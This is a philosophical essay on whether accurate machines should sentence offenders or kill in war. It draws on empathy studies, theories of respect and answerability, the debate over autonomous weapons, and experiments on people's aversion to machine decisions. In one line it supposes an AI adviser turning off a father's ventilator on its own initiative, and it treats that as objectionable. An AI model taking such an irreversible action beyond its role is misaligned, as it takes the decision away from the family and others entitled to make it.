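*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by AI. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the studies with 272 people and a different model, and found a somewhat larger difference (0.47 standard deviations, against 0.34 in the original). Believing that a human had written the reply clearly raised people's ratings of how far the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. The effect on ratings of how well the writer understood them was smaller and not statistically significant.

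Labelling advice as human or AI does not always change how empathic people find it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate relationship advice from humans and from GPT-4. In their second experiment, with 500 participants, the AI's advice scored 4.17 out of 5 for detecting the other person's emotional state, against 3.50 for human advice, and the label made no significant difference. The AI's advice had no such lead on seeming to share the emotion, but the label did affect that score. Advice from either source scored 3.41 on average when participants thought a human had written it and 3.08 when they thought an AI had. The researchers had picked the most human-sounding texts from each source, so ordinary chatbot advice might do worse.

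Many people also want a human reply even if they would rate it lower. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. According to *The AI empathy paradox*, they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time. One explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's article is that human empathy requires sacrifice. Unlike a chatbot, a friend who sits up with you until two in the morning gives up sleep to do so.

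### What the ratings measure

The ratings show that language models are good at writing replies that people find understanding and kind. Gueorguieva and colleagues partly explained how the models do this by labelling each phrase by its function, such as validating a feeling or giving advice. A single template fitted between 83 and 90 percent of the AI replies in their main sample. The models typically restated what the person had said, told them that their feelings made sense, and then gave advice. Human replies varied more, and 17 percent of those in the first study mentioned the writer's own experience, while none of the AI replies did. The psychologist Mark Thornton, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy" and compares it to the average of many people's guesses at the weight of a cow, which is more accurate than most of the individual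 guesses.

High ratings are therefore no evidence that a model feels anything, just as a condolence card can comfort a widow without feeling sad. Nor do lower ratings after disclosure show that the model feels nothing, because in the study by Rubin and colleagues, AI wrote the replies in both groups while the label changed. As *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out, people are judging the reply when they rate it highly and its source when they rate it lower after disclosure.

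The ratings are more relevant to cognitive empathy. A model can't regularly write a fitting reply to a stranger's bad news unless something in it tracks what people in that situation tend to feel. Some philosophers would consider that most of what a machine needs. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) requires empathy of any artificial moral agent, meaning that the robot must recognise what others need, give their needs moral weight and act accordingly. For example, a robot that rushes to help must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. DeBaets thinks engineers could build this without settling whether the robot is conscious.

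Writing a comforting reply is still a different task from making a decision. The model can tell the robber that his fear of prison makes sense and tell the cashier that her anger at him does too, but no sentencing decision can give both of them what they want. None of these experiments tested whether a system that writes kind replies also divides benefits and burdens fairly. Festor and colleagues mention a hope, which they trace to Bloom, that simulated empathy could avoid the partiality of human empathy. That would be an advantage over Batson's participants, but researchers would have to test it by giving the machine Sheri's waiting list rather than asking people how its letters made them feel.

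### Which claim would count against delegation

If the sentencing system makes fewer mistakes than a judge, the argument doesn't depend on whether people need empathy to know what is right. The system has reached the right sentence in another way, as Grandin might.

The claim that people need empathy to be moved to do right fails for a similar reason. A psychopath who knows that theft is wrong may steal because he wants the money and nothing holds him back, but an accurate sentencing system already gives the right sentences, however it produces them. People who fear a court or an army without compassion mostly fear bad results, which the assumption of accuracy sets aside.

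Only the claim that moral agency requires empathy would count against even a perfectly accurate machine. If only moral agents may make grave decisions, that claim would exclude any machine without the required kind of empathy from making them. Future machines may well have cognitive empathy, and current ones may have some already. So to exclude machines, the claim has to be that moral agency requires affective empathy or concern, and that this involves actual feelings rather than behaviour that resembles them.

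That claim is hard to support with what we know about human beings. Even if every human moral agent began by sharing other people's feelings, a different kind of being might become a moral agent in another way, just as most children learn language by ear but deaf children can learn it by eye. The evidence from psychopaths doesn't show whether affective empathy is necessary, since they lack more than that. If opponents of delegation would keep a scrupulous judge who feels nothing for anyone, they need to find something other than empathy that she has and the machine lacks. Perhaps the difference is that the robber can make a claim on her, as one person to another, and she can owe him an answer.

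## Reasons that hold between persons

A man on a crowded bus is standing on your foot. Darwall (2007) uses a case like this in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* to distinguish two ways of giving him a reason to move. You might wince, so that he sees your pain and wants it to stop. Your pain is a reason for anyone who can relieve it, including a passenger who could nudge him aside, and he can notice it without your speaking to him. Or you might say "Get off my foot", which is a demand on him in particular. To accept the demand as valid, he must accept that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he stays. Darwall calls the reason a demand gives "second-personal". It is interpersonal because it depends on a relation in which one person may make claims and the other must answer to them.

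The pain and the demand favour the same act, but the demand also implies that the other person is answerable to you for it. Darwall imagines someone who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet, and thinks nothing matters more, but denies that he is answerable to anyone for doing so. He doesn't think you have a right that he keep off your foot, so if he slipped, he would see no need to apologise to you. An accurate sentencing system may be like this man. If it shortens the robber's sentence whenever the file mentions a sick brother, the robber's plea is only evidence of the brother's need, like the wince, and a social worker's report would do just as well.

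A demand also presupposes that the person who receives it can see its point, whereas you can tell a confused patient to take her pills without supposing this. Darwall argues that you can hold someone responsible for ignoring a demand only if he can recognise your authority and hold himself responsible. Even a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups presupposes this, because otherwise she would merely be threatening him. So the robber can make a claim on whoever sentences him only if the decider can recognise it as a claim, give it weight because the robber has the standing to make it, and accept blame for ignoring it.

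*Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a paradox in combining Darwall's claims that a demand gives someone a reason he would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation works this way. If you were asleep on a beach, a man standing on your foot would be obliged to get off, though you had demanded nothing. Darwall can reply that members of the moral community already demand of one another that they not step on feet. This seems right, but it means a valid demand doesn't require a conversation. The robber could have a claim to a fair sentence even if he never got to put it to whoever decides.

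### Resentment and the objective attitude

If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, used this example to show how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to the participant attitude, which we take when we are involved with others as people. When we take the objective attitude, we see someone as a problem to manage, treat or avoid. We can fight or negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

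"He was pushed" excuses a man for one injury, but we could still resent him for another. "He's only a child" gives us a reason to move towards the objective attitude, which most people would take towards a sentencing system. If a bug adds two years to the robber's term, an engineer fixes the bug and nobody wonders whether to forgive the software. A decider must be capable of goodwill and contempt to be a fit object of resentment. It must also be able to apologise, and for Strawson, asking for forgiveness involves admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and renouncing that attitude. A language model can write a good apology, but it has no attitude to renounce if none lay behind the prison sentence.

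People also worry that the machine would treat the robber as a case to process. Human officials do this too. Strawson notes that we can take the objective attitude towards normal adults, as an aid to policy or as a refuge from the strains of involvement, though not for long. A judge with a heavy caseload probably takes it at times. We also wouldn't want her to be as involved as the cashier whom the robber threatened, and a judge who resented him should pass the case to a colleague. Indignation suits her better, because it is what Strawson calls an impersonal counterpart of resentment, which we can feel on someone else's behalf. So if sentencing requires the participant attitude, it must require a form that a stranger can take.

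### Treatment we can justify to each other

People sometimes demand things they have no right to, and a theory of interpersonal reasons should help us tell which demands are valid. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) restates a theory on which morality consists of standards that we can justify to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1998 formula, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", because the theory rests on the reasons people have to accept or reject a principle, not on any actual or hypothetical agreement.

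Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive, because whether my reasons for rejecting a principle are good enough depends on the reasons people in other positions have for wanting it. The philosopher Gerald Gaus holds instead that each person judges a principle by his own standards. Scanlon objects that, on this view, one person who thought the poor undeserving could block any duty to help them.

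The robber can object to a principle that lets courts use the more accurate sentencing system, on the grounds that no person would weigh his plea. But like everyone else who faces trial, he has a reason to want fewer wrong sentences, and the system lowers his own risk of getting one. He might do better to object to how the system reaches its decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Scanlon's test also applies to ways of reasoning, so the robber could reject a principle that let courts imprison people for reasons that nobody can state. This objection is serious if the system produces only a number, but much weaker if, as we have assumed, its written justifications are as good as a competent judge's.

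Scanlon's theory requires less of the decider than Darwall's or Strawson's does. A decision can be justifiable to someone even if its maker cannot justify it to them, just as a will can be fair to a dead woman's children although she can no longer explain it. Somebody has to compare the reasons of everyone affected, but this could be the legislature that approved the system. Scanlon also quotes John Rawls's remark that mutual respect requires people to address reasons to those concerned "when called for". That adds a duty to answer the robber, but someone other than the decider could give the answer.

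### Adam and the advice app

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that morality is personal in a stronger sense. In Sparrow's example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years with a lower quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

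Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam seems shallow. Sparrow's explanation can be set out like this:

1. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who cannot hand it over as he could hand over a calculation.
2. The force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it.
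3. A machine has no life that could give its words this force, and no decision is its own in the sense that it could feel remorse for it.
4. So a machine can offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics.

Premise 1 is meant to explain why any remorse Adam comes to feel will be about his own decision, not the app's deliberations. In support of premise 2, Sparrow points out that a sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel. A woman who once faced the same choice about her own mother can tell Adam that he will have to live with it, and he has reason to listen. In Gaita's terms, she stands behind her words. For premise 3, Sparrow argues that we distinguish real remorse from false partly by people's faces, voices and bodies, and that no amount of machine output could settle whether a machine's remorse was real.

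Adam would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned a bishop, done as he was told and slept well, so the example doesn't show that the app is the problem. Premise 1 also fits Adam better than it fits a judge. The dilemma is his because the man in the coma is his father, and a neighbour couldn't take Adam's place. But if the robber's judge falls ill, another judge reads the file and takes over, and it would be alarming if the sentence depended on what either of them had been through. Sparrow could reply that whichever judge passes the sentence has to live with it. The prospect of remorse may well make her more careful, but by assumption the machine makes fewer mistakes without feeling any remorse.

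Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies that someone facing a dilemma can still need an expert adviser, and that a machine might be the best one available. In Gogoshin's version of the case, an AI named Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is stuck and running out of time. He knew his father better than anyone else did, and Hal knows him best, so he asks Hal which choice best fits his own values and his father's. Gogoshin thinks we would not criticise Adam for this, and that he would still be responsible for the decision.

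Gogoshin also doubts that a moral agent needs remorse, because a machine might detect what matters morally, and be moved by it, without feeling any. A person might also read a message on a tea towel, decide that it was right and try to live by it, without knowing who put it there. This is a good reply to premise 2, since a consideration can be good whoever mentions it. The example of Hal proves less, because Hal tells Adam about Adam's own values and then Adam decides. Gogoshin accepts that this doesn't make Hal an ethical expert. Someone could approve of everything Adam does in this version and still object if Hal turned off the ventilator on its own initiative.

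### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow's later account of standing behind one's words depends less on the speaker's life. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, hasn't really asserted it. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things may be reliable, but it isn't vouching for anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk until a person vouches for them. If someone challenges that person, "the machine said so" may be an excuse, but it doesn't justify the claim. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly holds that people can assess what a language model produces, but that the model doesn't take part in holding others to their commitments.

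*Artificial Persons* is more optimistic about machines. It argues that an AI without feelings could still have attachments and loyalties in the sense that matters for personhood, if it valued other people's well-being for its own sake. Such a machine might want the robber to get a fair sentence. To answer to him, it would also have to treat his complaint as one he was entitled to make, and stand by what it told him.

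### Statutes, examiners and officials

If every important decision about a person required a personal exchange with whoever made it, many ordinary practices would be wrong. A driver may have to obey a speed limit set by legislators who died long ago. Darwall doesn't regard statutes as exceptions, because authorities who promulgate a law address its demands to everyone subject to it. So an interpersonal reason can reach someone through a written text. Drivers may even prefer an impersonal procedure. According to *A moral companion*, the computer scientist Donald Michie observed in the 1960s that they would rather have a traffic light than a policeman, because they could trust the light to be fair. But speed limits and traffic lights apply the same simple rule to everyone, which doesn't require judging what a particular driver deserves.

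An examiner does judge individuals. Suppose a student fails by two marks, and the examiner knows her only as candidate 4417. Anonymity is meant to stop her from pleading with him, since a plea might win her marks that her essay didn't earn. If she was ill on the day, she can tell a committee, which may let her sit the exam again. The university can consider her illness separately because it has no bearing on how good the essay is. A court can't easily separate the robber's circumstances from the sentence, because they bear on what the sentence should be.

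Officials sometimes have to follow rules that allow no exceptions. If a woman applies for a housing benefit a day late because she was in hospital, the clerk may listen and say he is sorry, but he must refuse her. Many people accept that clerks should work this way, because a clerk who could make exceptions might make them for his friends. But the clerk's sympathy does little for her if nobody can change the decision, and she would be better off if a machine refused her and a tribunal could overrule it.

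So a decision can be acceptable even if the person it affects never communicated with the decision-maker. A more plausible requirement is that they can put their claim to someone who can answer it and change the result.

### Whether it is enough that somebody answers

Many people may have to answer for what a machine does, even if there is a responsibility gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that someone must answer for a harm if he caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if he did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck owes the parents an account of what happened. He may only be able to tell them that he did his best and could not have prevented it, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener thinks many of the people who build, test, regulate and use an AI system can be answerable in this way, so the practical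 difficulty is that there are too many of them.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, doubt that these people stand in the right relation to those whom the system harms. They compare a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient with a professional who never meets patients and only checks samples of an automated system's diagnoses. In both cases, an error leaves a patient permanently disabled. The doctor may be no better able than the checker to explain the mistake, but she has to face the patient and may lose her reputation, confidence and livelihood. Vallor and Vierkant call the checker's lack of this exposure a "vulnerability gap". They argue that blame and resentment make people more responsible only if those people are exposed to them, and that large organisations often shield the people behind a system. They add that a victim may care less about an explanation than about an apology,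 a remedy or a reform.

A court could close much of this gap. Suppose it appoints an official who must meet any defendant who objects to his sentence, who can change the sentence, and whose career suffers if she does the job badly. The robber can tell her about his brother. She can apologise if the system overlooked this, and he can resent her if she doesn't listen. If he asks why he got seven years, she might say the system makes fewer mistakes than judges. That explains why the state uses it, but not why he got seven years instead of six. Or she might check the system's written justification against the file and tell him she agrees with it. Then she is vouching for the sentence, but she has also had to weigh his case herself.

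This should satisfy a defendant who wants someone to hear him and give him reasons, but not one who thinks a person should have weighed his case before he went to prison. The second defendant has to explain why he is owed a person's judgment when candidate 4417 isn't owed a conversation with her examiner. For the soldier, any answer would come too late if the weapon kills him. An official can explain the decision to his family, but he can never put a claim to the official himself, and the same is true of a soldier killed by a shell.

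## Whether only persons can show respect for persons

An examiner can treat a candidate with respect without ever learning her name. He reads her essay to the end, marks what she wrote instead of guessing from her handwriting what sort of student she is, and doesn't read her worst sentence aloud in the common room. A machine could do all this too. But some philosophers would say the machine did not respect her, because only a person can respect a person. They would say this is what is wrong with letting machines decide whom to imprison or kill.

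### Esteem and standing

In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), Darwall distinguished appraisal respect from recognition respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character, or of how well she does something such as playing tennis. People can earn it and lose it, and some deserve more of it than others. Recognition respect is giving a fact due weight when deciding what to do. One such fact is that someone is a person, and we owe everyone equal recognition respect as a person, whatever we think of them.

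Soldiers who admire a captured sniper's skill but torture him anyway have appraisal respect for him but no recognition respect. A judge who thinks the robber a bully and a coward can still show him recognition respect by hearing him out and refusing to give him a longer sentence than he deserves. Only recognition respect matters to the argument against delegation, since nobody thinks a court must admire the people it sends to prison.

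Recognition respect can be an attitude, a way of acting, or something an act expresses. A judge has the attitude if the robber's standing as a person limits what she is willing to do to him, even when nobody is watching. The claim that only persons can have this attitude towards persons is nearly trivial, because having it requires recognising a moral reason and acting on it, which is most of what it takes to be a moral agent. If a machine ever acquired the attitude, we would have to count it as a moral agent and perhaps as a person, so it would hardly be a counterexample. But the claim therefore adds little to the premise that the machine is not a moral agent, and it doesn't explain why the robber should care what attitude lies behind his sentence.

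It is much less obvious that only persons can act respectfully. A nurse who draws the curtain before she examines a patient treats him with respect, even if she is thinking about her lunch. A motor could also draw the curtain. It would only be doing what respect requires, without respecting anybody, but the patient mainly wanted the curtain closed. The sentencing system could likewise let the robber speak before it set his term, keep his medical history out of the published judgment, and ignore his accent.

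What an act expresses depends on how people understand it. Suppose a hospital tells a woman by automated text message that she has cancer. The message is accurate and polite, and a doctor would have told her the same thing. She may still feel insulted by the hospital, which didn't think her worth ten minutes of a doctor's time. People can also express respect through a machine, as when a town sets a motor to lower its flag every year on the anniversary of a mining disaster. So if using a machine to sentence or kill someone expresses disrespect, the disrespect comes from the people who chose to use it.

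### Nagel on hostility between persons

Those who oppose letting even an accurate machine make grave decisions need a reason why such decisions require the attitude of respect and not only respectful conduct. For killing in war, many draw on *War and Massacre*, an essay from the Vietnam War era in which Nagel (1972) argued that some restrictions on how to fight do not depend simply on their usefulness. On this view, hostility is a relation between persons. If I attack you, something about you must make the attack appropriate, and good results alone are not enough. Whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject", and he should be able to recognise himself as its object.

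Nagel thinks you can fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at you and still treat him as a person, because you are responding to the threat he poses. You may not shoot his wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him. That might stop him just as well, but nothing about them makes it appropriate to attack them. The principle also limits how we may treat people we are allowed to attack. A weapon designed to disfigure a soldier, for example, does more than stop him from fighting.

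Read strictly, the principle would rule out much more than massacres. A man shot from behind by a sniper never recognises himself as the object of anything, and neither does a platoon killed in its sleep by artillery. If soldiers may fight in these ways, the principle can require only that attackers choose their targets because of something that makes attacking them appropriate, such as their being engaged in fighting.

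Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, applied the principle to autonomous weapons. Sparrow granted that such weapons might one day pick out lawful targets more reliably than people do, at least in settings with few civilians, such as fighting between submarines. The argument is meant to show that something would still be wrong:

1. Even in war, whoever kills a person must stand in a relation of respect to him, which includes acknowledging what makes him a legitimate target.
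2. When an autonomous weapon attacks, there is in a sense "no one who decides" whether the target should live or die.
3. So nobody stands in the required relation to him.
4. So it is wrong to kill him in this way, however accurate the weapon is.

This supports the complaint that somebody should have decided about this particular man and nobody did. But Sparrow saw that premise 2 treats the robot as the one who kills. If the weapon is a tool, the relation can hold between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. The missile at least kills the particular people in the building at those coordinates, whereas a mine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible in these cases, it should be possible with an autonomous weapon.

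Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make us more uneasy about missiles and mines. Calling the weapon a mere tool is also in some tension with praising its ability to make complex decisions without human help. The more it decides, the harder it is to believe that it conveys the officer's intention to the man it kills. But this reply applies only to weapons with something like agency of their own, and Sparrow concedes that at least some of the weapons then being designed would probably have none.

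The officer who sends a weapon against the five soldiers can satisfy the looser version of Nagel's principle. He attacks them because they are enemy soldiers at the front, and he would not have sent the weapon against five farmers. He can also answer for the death. Madock quotes an earlier paper in which Sparrow held that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. An officer who reports that he ordered the attack and explains why accepts responsibility about as well as an artillery commander can.

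### Civilians and the soldiers' own side

Jenkins and Purves (2016), two of the philosophers who had devised the argument from right reasons, replied to Sparrow that same year in a paper also called *Robots and Respect*. They denied that there is a real difference between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept. If using a long-range missile neither fails to express respect for the enemy nor expresses disrespect, they argued, the same is true of using an autonomous weapon. They also argued that respect can favour using autonomous weapons. Suppose it would be permissible to send soldiers into a town, but autonomous weapons would kill fewer of its civilians. Jenkins and Purves think sending the weapons would then be consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it.

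Sparrow had already questioned the appeal to civilian lives. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard when innocent lives are at stake is perfection, because a person could always refrain from deliberately or negligently killing civilians, even if people often fail to. This answers the soldier well, but it is a weaker answer to a general choosing between soldiers and machines, because he has no perfect soldiers to send. If he sends real ones because they could in principle have behaved perfectly, the additional civilians who die have a strong complaint against him.

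The civilians might themselves ask for the machines to be used. Sparrow discusses a claim by the historian Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which destroyed far more. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, since these people are choosing between two threats to their lives that they may have done nothing to bring about. That seems right, but the preference still matters. A hostage who asks for a soft rope instead of a rough one hasn't consented to being tied up, but a kidnapper who hears the request and uses the rough rope anyway wrongs him further. Likewise, the civilians' preference doesn't make the war permissible, but it would be strange for an army to ignore it in order to show respect to enemy soldiers.

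Jenkins and Purves add that an army also owes respect to its own soldiers. Some philosophers think states exploit soldiers morally by making vulnerable young people carry the responsibility for killing. A state that sent machines instead would spare them that responsibility. This reason for using machines doesn't depend on their accuracy, and Sparrow leaves it out of his argument.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the view that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. Sparrow disputes the common explanation that such weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, arguing that even anti-personnel mines can do little harm to civilians if an army fences off and marks the minefield. And if the fault were harm to civilians, we wouldn't need a separate category of evil weapons. Anyone willing to use any weapon as soon as it does more good than harm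 doesn't really believe in the category, but only the most hardline deontologist would refuse to use an evil weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. Sparrow makes the more careful claim that using one is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives.

This narrows the disagreement considerably. Suppose an autonomous weapon would save two hundred civilians. Sparrow could agree with Jenkins and Purves that the army should use it. They would then disagree only about whether the army had anything to regret besides the deaths.

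### Dying with dignity

Others make a similar objection in terms of human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that nobody may take a human life without recognising the target as a human being and understanding the value of that life, which a machine cannot do. The lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a weapon which kills by algorithm reduces a person to a target and leaves him no chance to appeal to his killer's humanity.

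"Dignity" can add something to "respect", because a violation of dignity need not depend on anyone's attitude. A prisoner kept naked in his cell suffers an indignity whatever his jailers think of him. But then we need to know how death by machine resembles that treatment, given that a bullet from an autonomous weapon hurts no more than the same bullet from a rifle.

Leveringhaus tests several answers, including the most familiar principle about dignity, Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means. Bombing civilians to frighten their government into surrender uses them as means, whereas bombing a munitions factory, knowing that some people nearby will die, does not. A commander who programs an autonomous weapon to hunt civilians therefore violates their dignity. But he would violate it just as much by sending aircraft, so the wrong lies in how he uses the weapon. Combatants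 have less protection because they have no moral claim that their enemies not attack them during combat. Following the just war theorist Michael Walzer, Leveringhaus describes them as human instruments of the state, who kill and die because they are combatants and not because of anything personal. If killing in war is already impersonal, using a machine doesn't remove a personal relation.

A critic can reply that a human gunner at least has a life to lose, so he understands what he is taking from someone else. Leveringhaus doubts that soldiers in modern war meet this condition either. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on people they never saw, and it is hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. This does not fully answer the critic, because the pilots could have thought about it, and one of them might have refused to bomb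 a target that looked like a school. A separate question is whether enemies have agreed to expose themselves only to beings that can recognize the value of human life.

Leveringhaus accepts moral limits on how to kill combatants. Burning a man to death would be excessive when a single shot would stop him, and international law bans blinding lasers even against soldiers. These limits mostly concern what the weapon does to the body, and an autonomous weapon that fires ordinary bullets doesn't exceed them. So Leveringhaus concludes that either many accepted ways of killing in war threaten dignity too, which would support pacifism, or none of them do.

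An opponent of autonomous weapons could accept the first alternative without becoming a pacifist. She could say that killing people with high-altitude bombs, long-range missiles or autonomous weapons shows them too little recognition, with each method showing less than the one before, and that armies should avoid all three when they can. This position is consistent and explains why many people dislike landmines. But it implies that autonomous weapons continue a long trend of distancing soldiers from the enemy and differ from earlier weapons only in degree.

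### Corpses, vermin and convention

Sparrow has a second argument that works even if the weapon is only a tool. Whether an act is respectful depends partly on shared social understandings. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's corpse cause him no suffering, but they do wrong because the act expresses contempt for him. What people count as mutilation varies between societies, though the duty to treat the dead with respect varies much less. Sparrow thinks most people already understand sending a robot to kill someone as treating him "like vermin". If so, an officer who sends one disrespects his enemies, whatever he privately feels about them.

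Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that the same missile kills in the same way whether a crewed helicopter or a robot fires it. Sparrow replies that the officer's means of killing is the whole robot, not just the missile. This reply is fair if the objection is about what the act expresses. Similarly, the woman with cancer can object to the text message even though a letter from her doctor would have contained the same words.

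The argument relies less on Nagel than it may seem to. Nagel wanted to show that certain restrictions on war are "neither arbitrary nor merely conventional". Sparrow keeps the duty to respect the enemy's humanity, which is not conventional, but he needs a convention to connect this duty to robots, and a different convention would connect it to something else.

Conventions about respect can also rest on bad reasons. Suppose the five soldiers come from a country where men think it shameful to die at the hands of a woman. The opposing army doesn't have to keep its women at home to spare the men's feelings, because the convention is contemptuous of women. Nothing so objectionable lies behind the dislike of killer robots, but the example shows that we have to ask what a convention is based on, not just whether it is widespread.

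Even a decent convention usually gives only a fairly weak reason to follow it. If a dead man is lying across a narrow road, passers-by would normally cover him and wait for the undertaker. But if he is blocking an ambulance, they may drag him aside by his feet, because someone in the ambulance could die. If sending a robot is wrong only because people regard it as an insult, it is hard to see how avoiding the insult could be worth the lives of many civilians. Sparrow admits that the case is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but thinks it can still support an international treaty against them, which would be easier to accept if the weapons saved few lives.

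### Nine studies of aversion

The convention-based argument depends on what people think. As evidence of widespread hostility to autonomous weapons, Sparrow relied on a 2013 American survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 39 percent of respondents strongly opposed such weapons and 16 percent somewhat opposed them. Carpenter didn't ask for their reasons, so some of them may have feared malfunctions or disliked war in general. A 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch included a question about reasons. About 61 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, and two-thirds of these agreed that they would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Since that is about 40 percent of all respondents, the view is widespread but not a settled convention.

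The best-known experiments on the wider question are in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). In six of its nine studies, participants rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for a particular decision-maker to make a grave decision. Some read about a person or a committee, and others about a computer.

| Decision | Outcome given to participants | Human | Machine |
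|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery to save a child from paralysis | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | He survives and four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same strike, with either a bad or a good outcome | Average of both | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

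The fifth study had 485 participants and the others about 240 each, before the researchers excluded those who failed simple questions about what they had read. In some of the studies, participants read that the computer totally lacked compassion, which might have prejudiced them against it. But the gap was nearly as large when Bigman and Gray repeated the first missile study without that description (2.77 against 1.65).

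Participants in five of these studies also rated how well the decision-maker could think and feel. The parole computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and only 1.20 for feeling, while the human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. These differences statistically accounted for part of the aversion to the parole computer, and for most or all of it in several other studies. This fits the idea that people want a decision-maker with a mind, but it doesn't show that the computer's apparent lack of feeling caused the aversion. In the eighth study, Bigman and Gray tried to make a medical computer seem able to feel. Some participants heard it say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it deny this in a flat voice. The permissibility ratings, 2.43 with the expressive voice and 2.29 with the flat one, did not differ significantly. But the expressive computer scored only 1.95 for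 feeling, so most participants probably didn't believe it had emotions.

The good outcomes don't show that people object to machines for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If a surgeon tosses a coin to decide whether to operate and the patient recovers, we can still think she should have used a better method. Participants who read that the child recovered may likewise have thought the computer got lucky.

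The ninth study came closer to our assumption that the machine is more accurate. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose whether a doctor or a computer should decide about the surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, 7 percent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 percent chose it. The other 28 percent preferred the doctor, although the doctor's decisions went wrong five times as often. However, in a larger group, each person rated only one decision-maker. The 95 percent computer got 2.63 and the 75 percent doctor 2.94, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People seem more willing to accept the machine when they compare the results side by side, as a government would when deciding whether to install one.

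People also accepted the machine more readily when it only gave advice. In the seventh study, Bigman and Gray gave 100 people three options for the surgery, and 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. All nine studies used online participants, who came from the United States and Canada in the main experiments. The researchers did not test whether people dislike machines making moral decisions more than they dislike machines making other decisions.

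Newer work suggests that the aversion depends on the machine's role. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making a moral decision from upholding a rule that someone else has made. For instance, a clothing company that has promised not to use forced labour needs someone to check its suppliers, and a human inspector may be under pressure from colleagues who want to keep a cheap supplier. Across five studies, people judged AI more favourably than humans in such roles because they did not suspect it of ulterior motives. So people may well accept a system that adds up fixed penalties but reject one that chooses a sentence between three and twelve years. The difference between these systems is close to the difference between a tool and a delegate.

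### What aversion can prove

Leveringhaus warns that the "yuck factor" is a notoriously unreliable guide to ethics. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between black and white people, though nothing was wrong with those marriages, and others felt no revulsion at slavery. We need some reason to think that a feeling responds to a moral fact before we treat it as evidence, and the studies offer only limited help with this. If people reject the parole computer because they think it reasons badly, they are judging its accuracy, which our assumption sets aside. If they reject it because it feels nothing, they agree with Véliz, but their agreement doesn't add an argument for that premise.

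The feeling still has some weight as evidence. Philosophers test their theories against widely shared judgments about cases, such as the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, and it would be arbitrary to ignore similar judgments about machines. But we trust the judgment about the surgeon partly because it doesn't change when we stipulate that the killing would save more lives. Support for the medical computer, however, rose from 7 percent to 72 percent when people learned that it made better decisions, which is what we would expect if many of them were mainly worried about mistakes.

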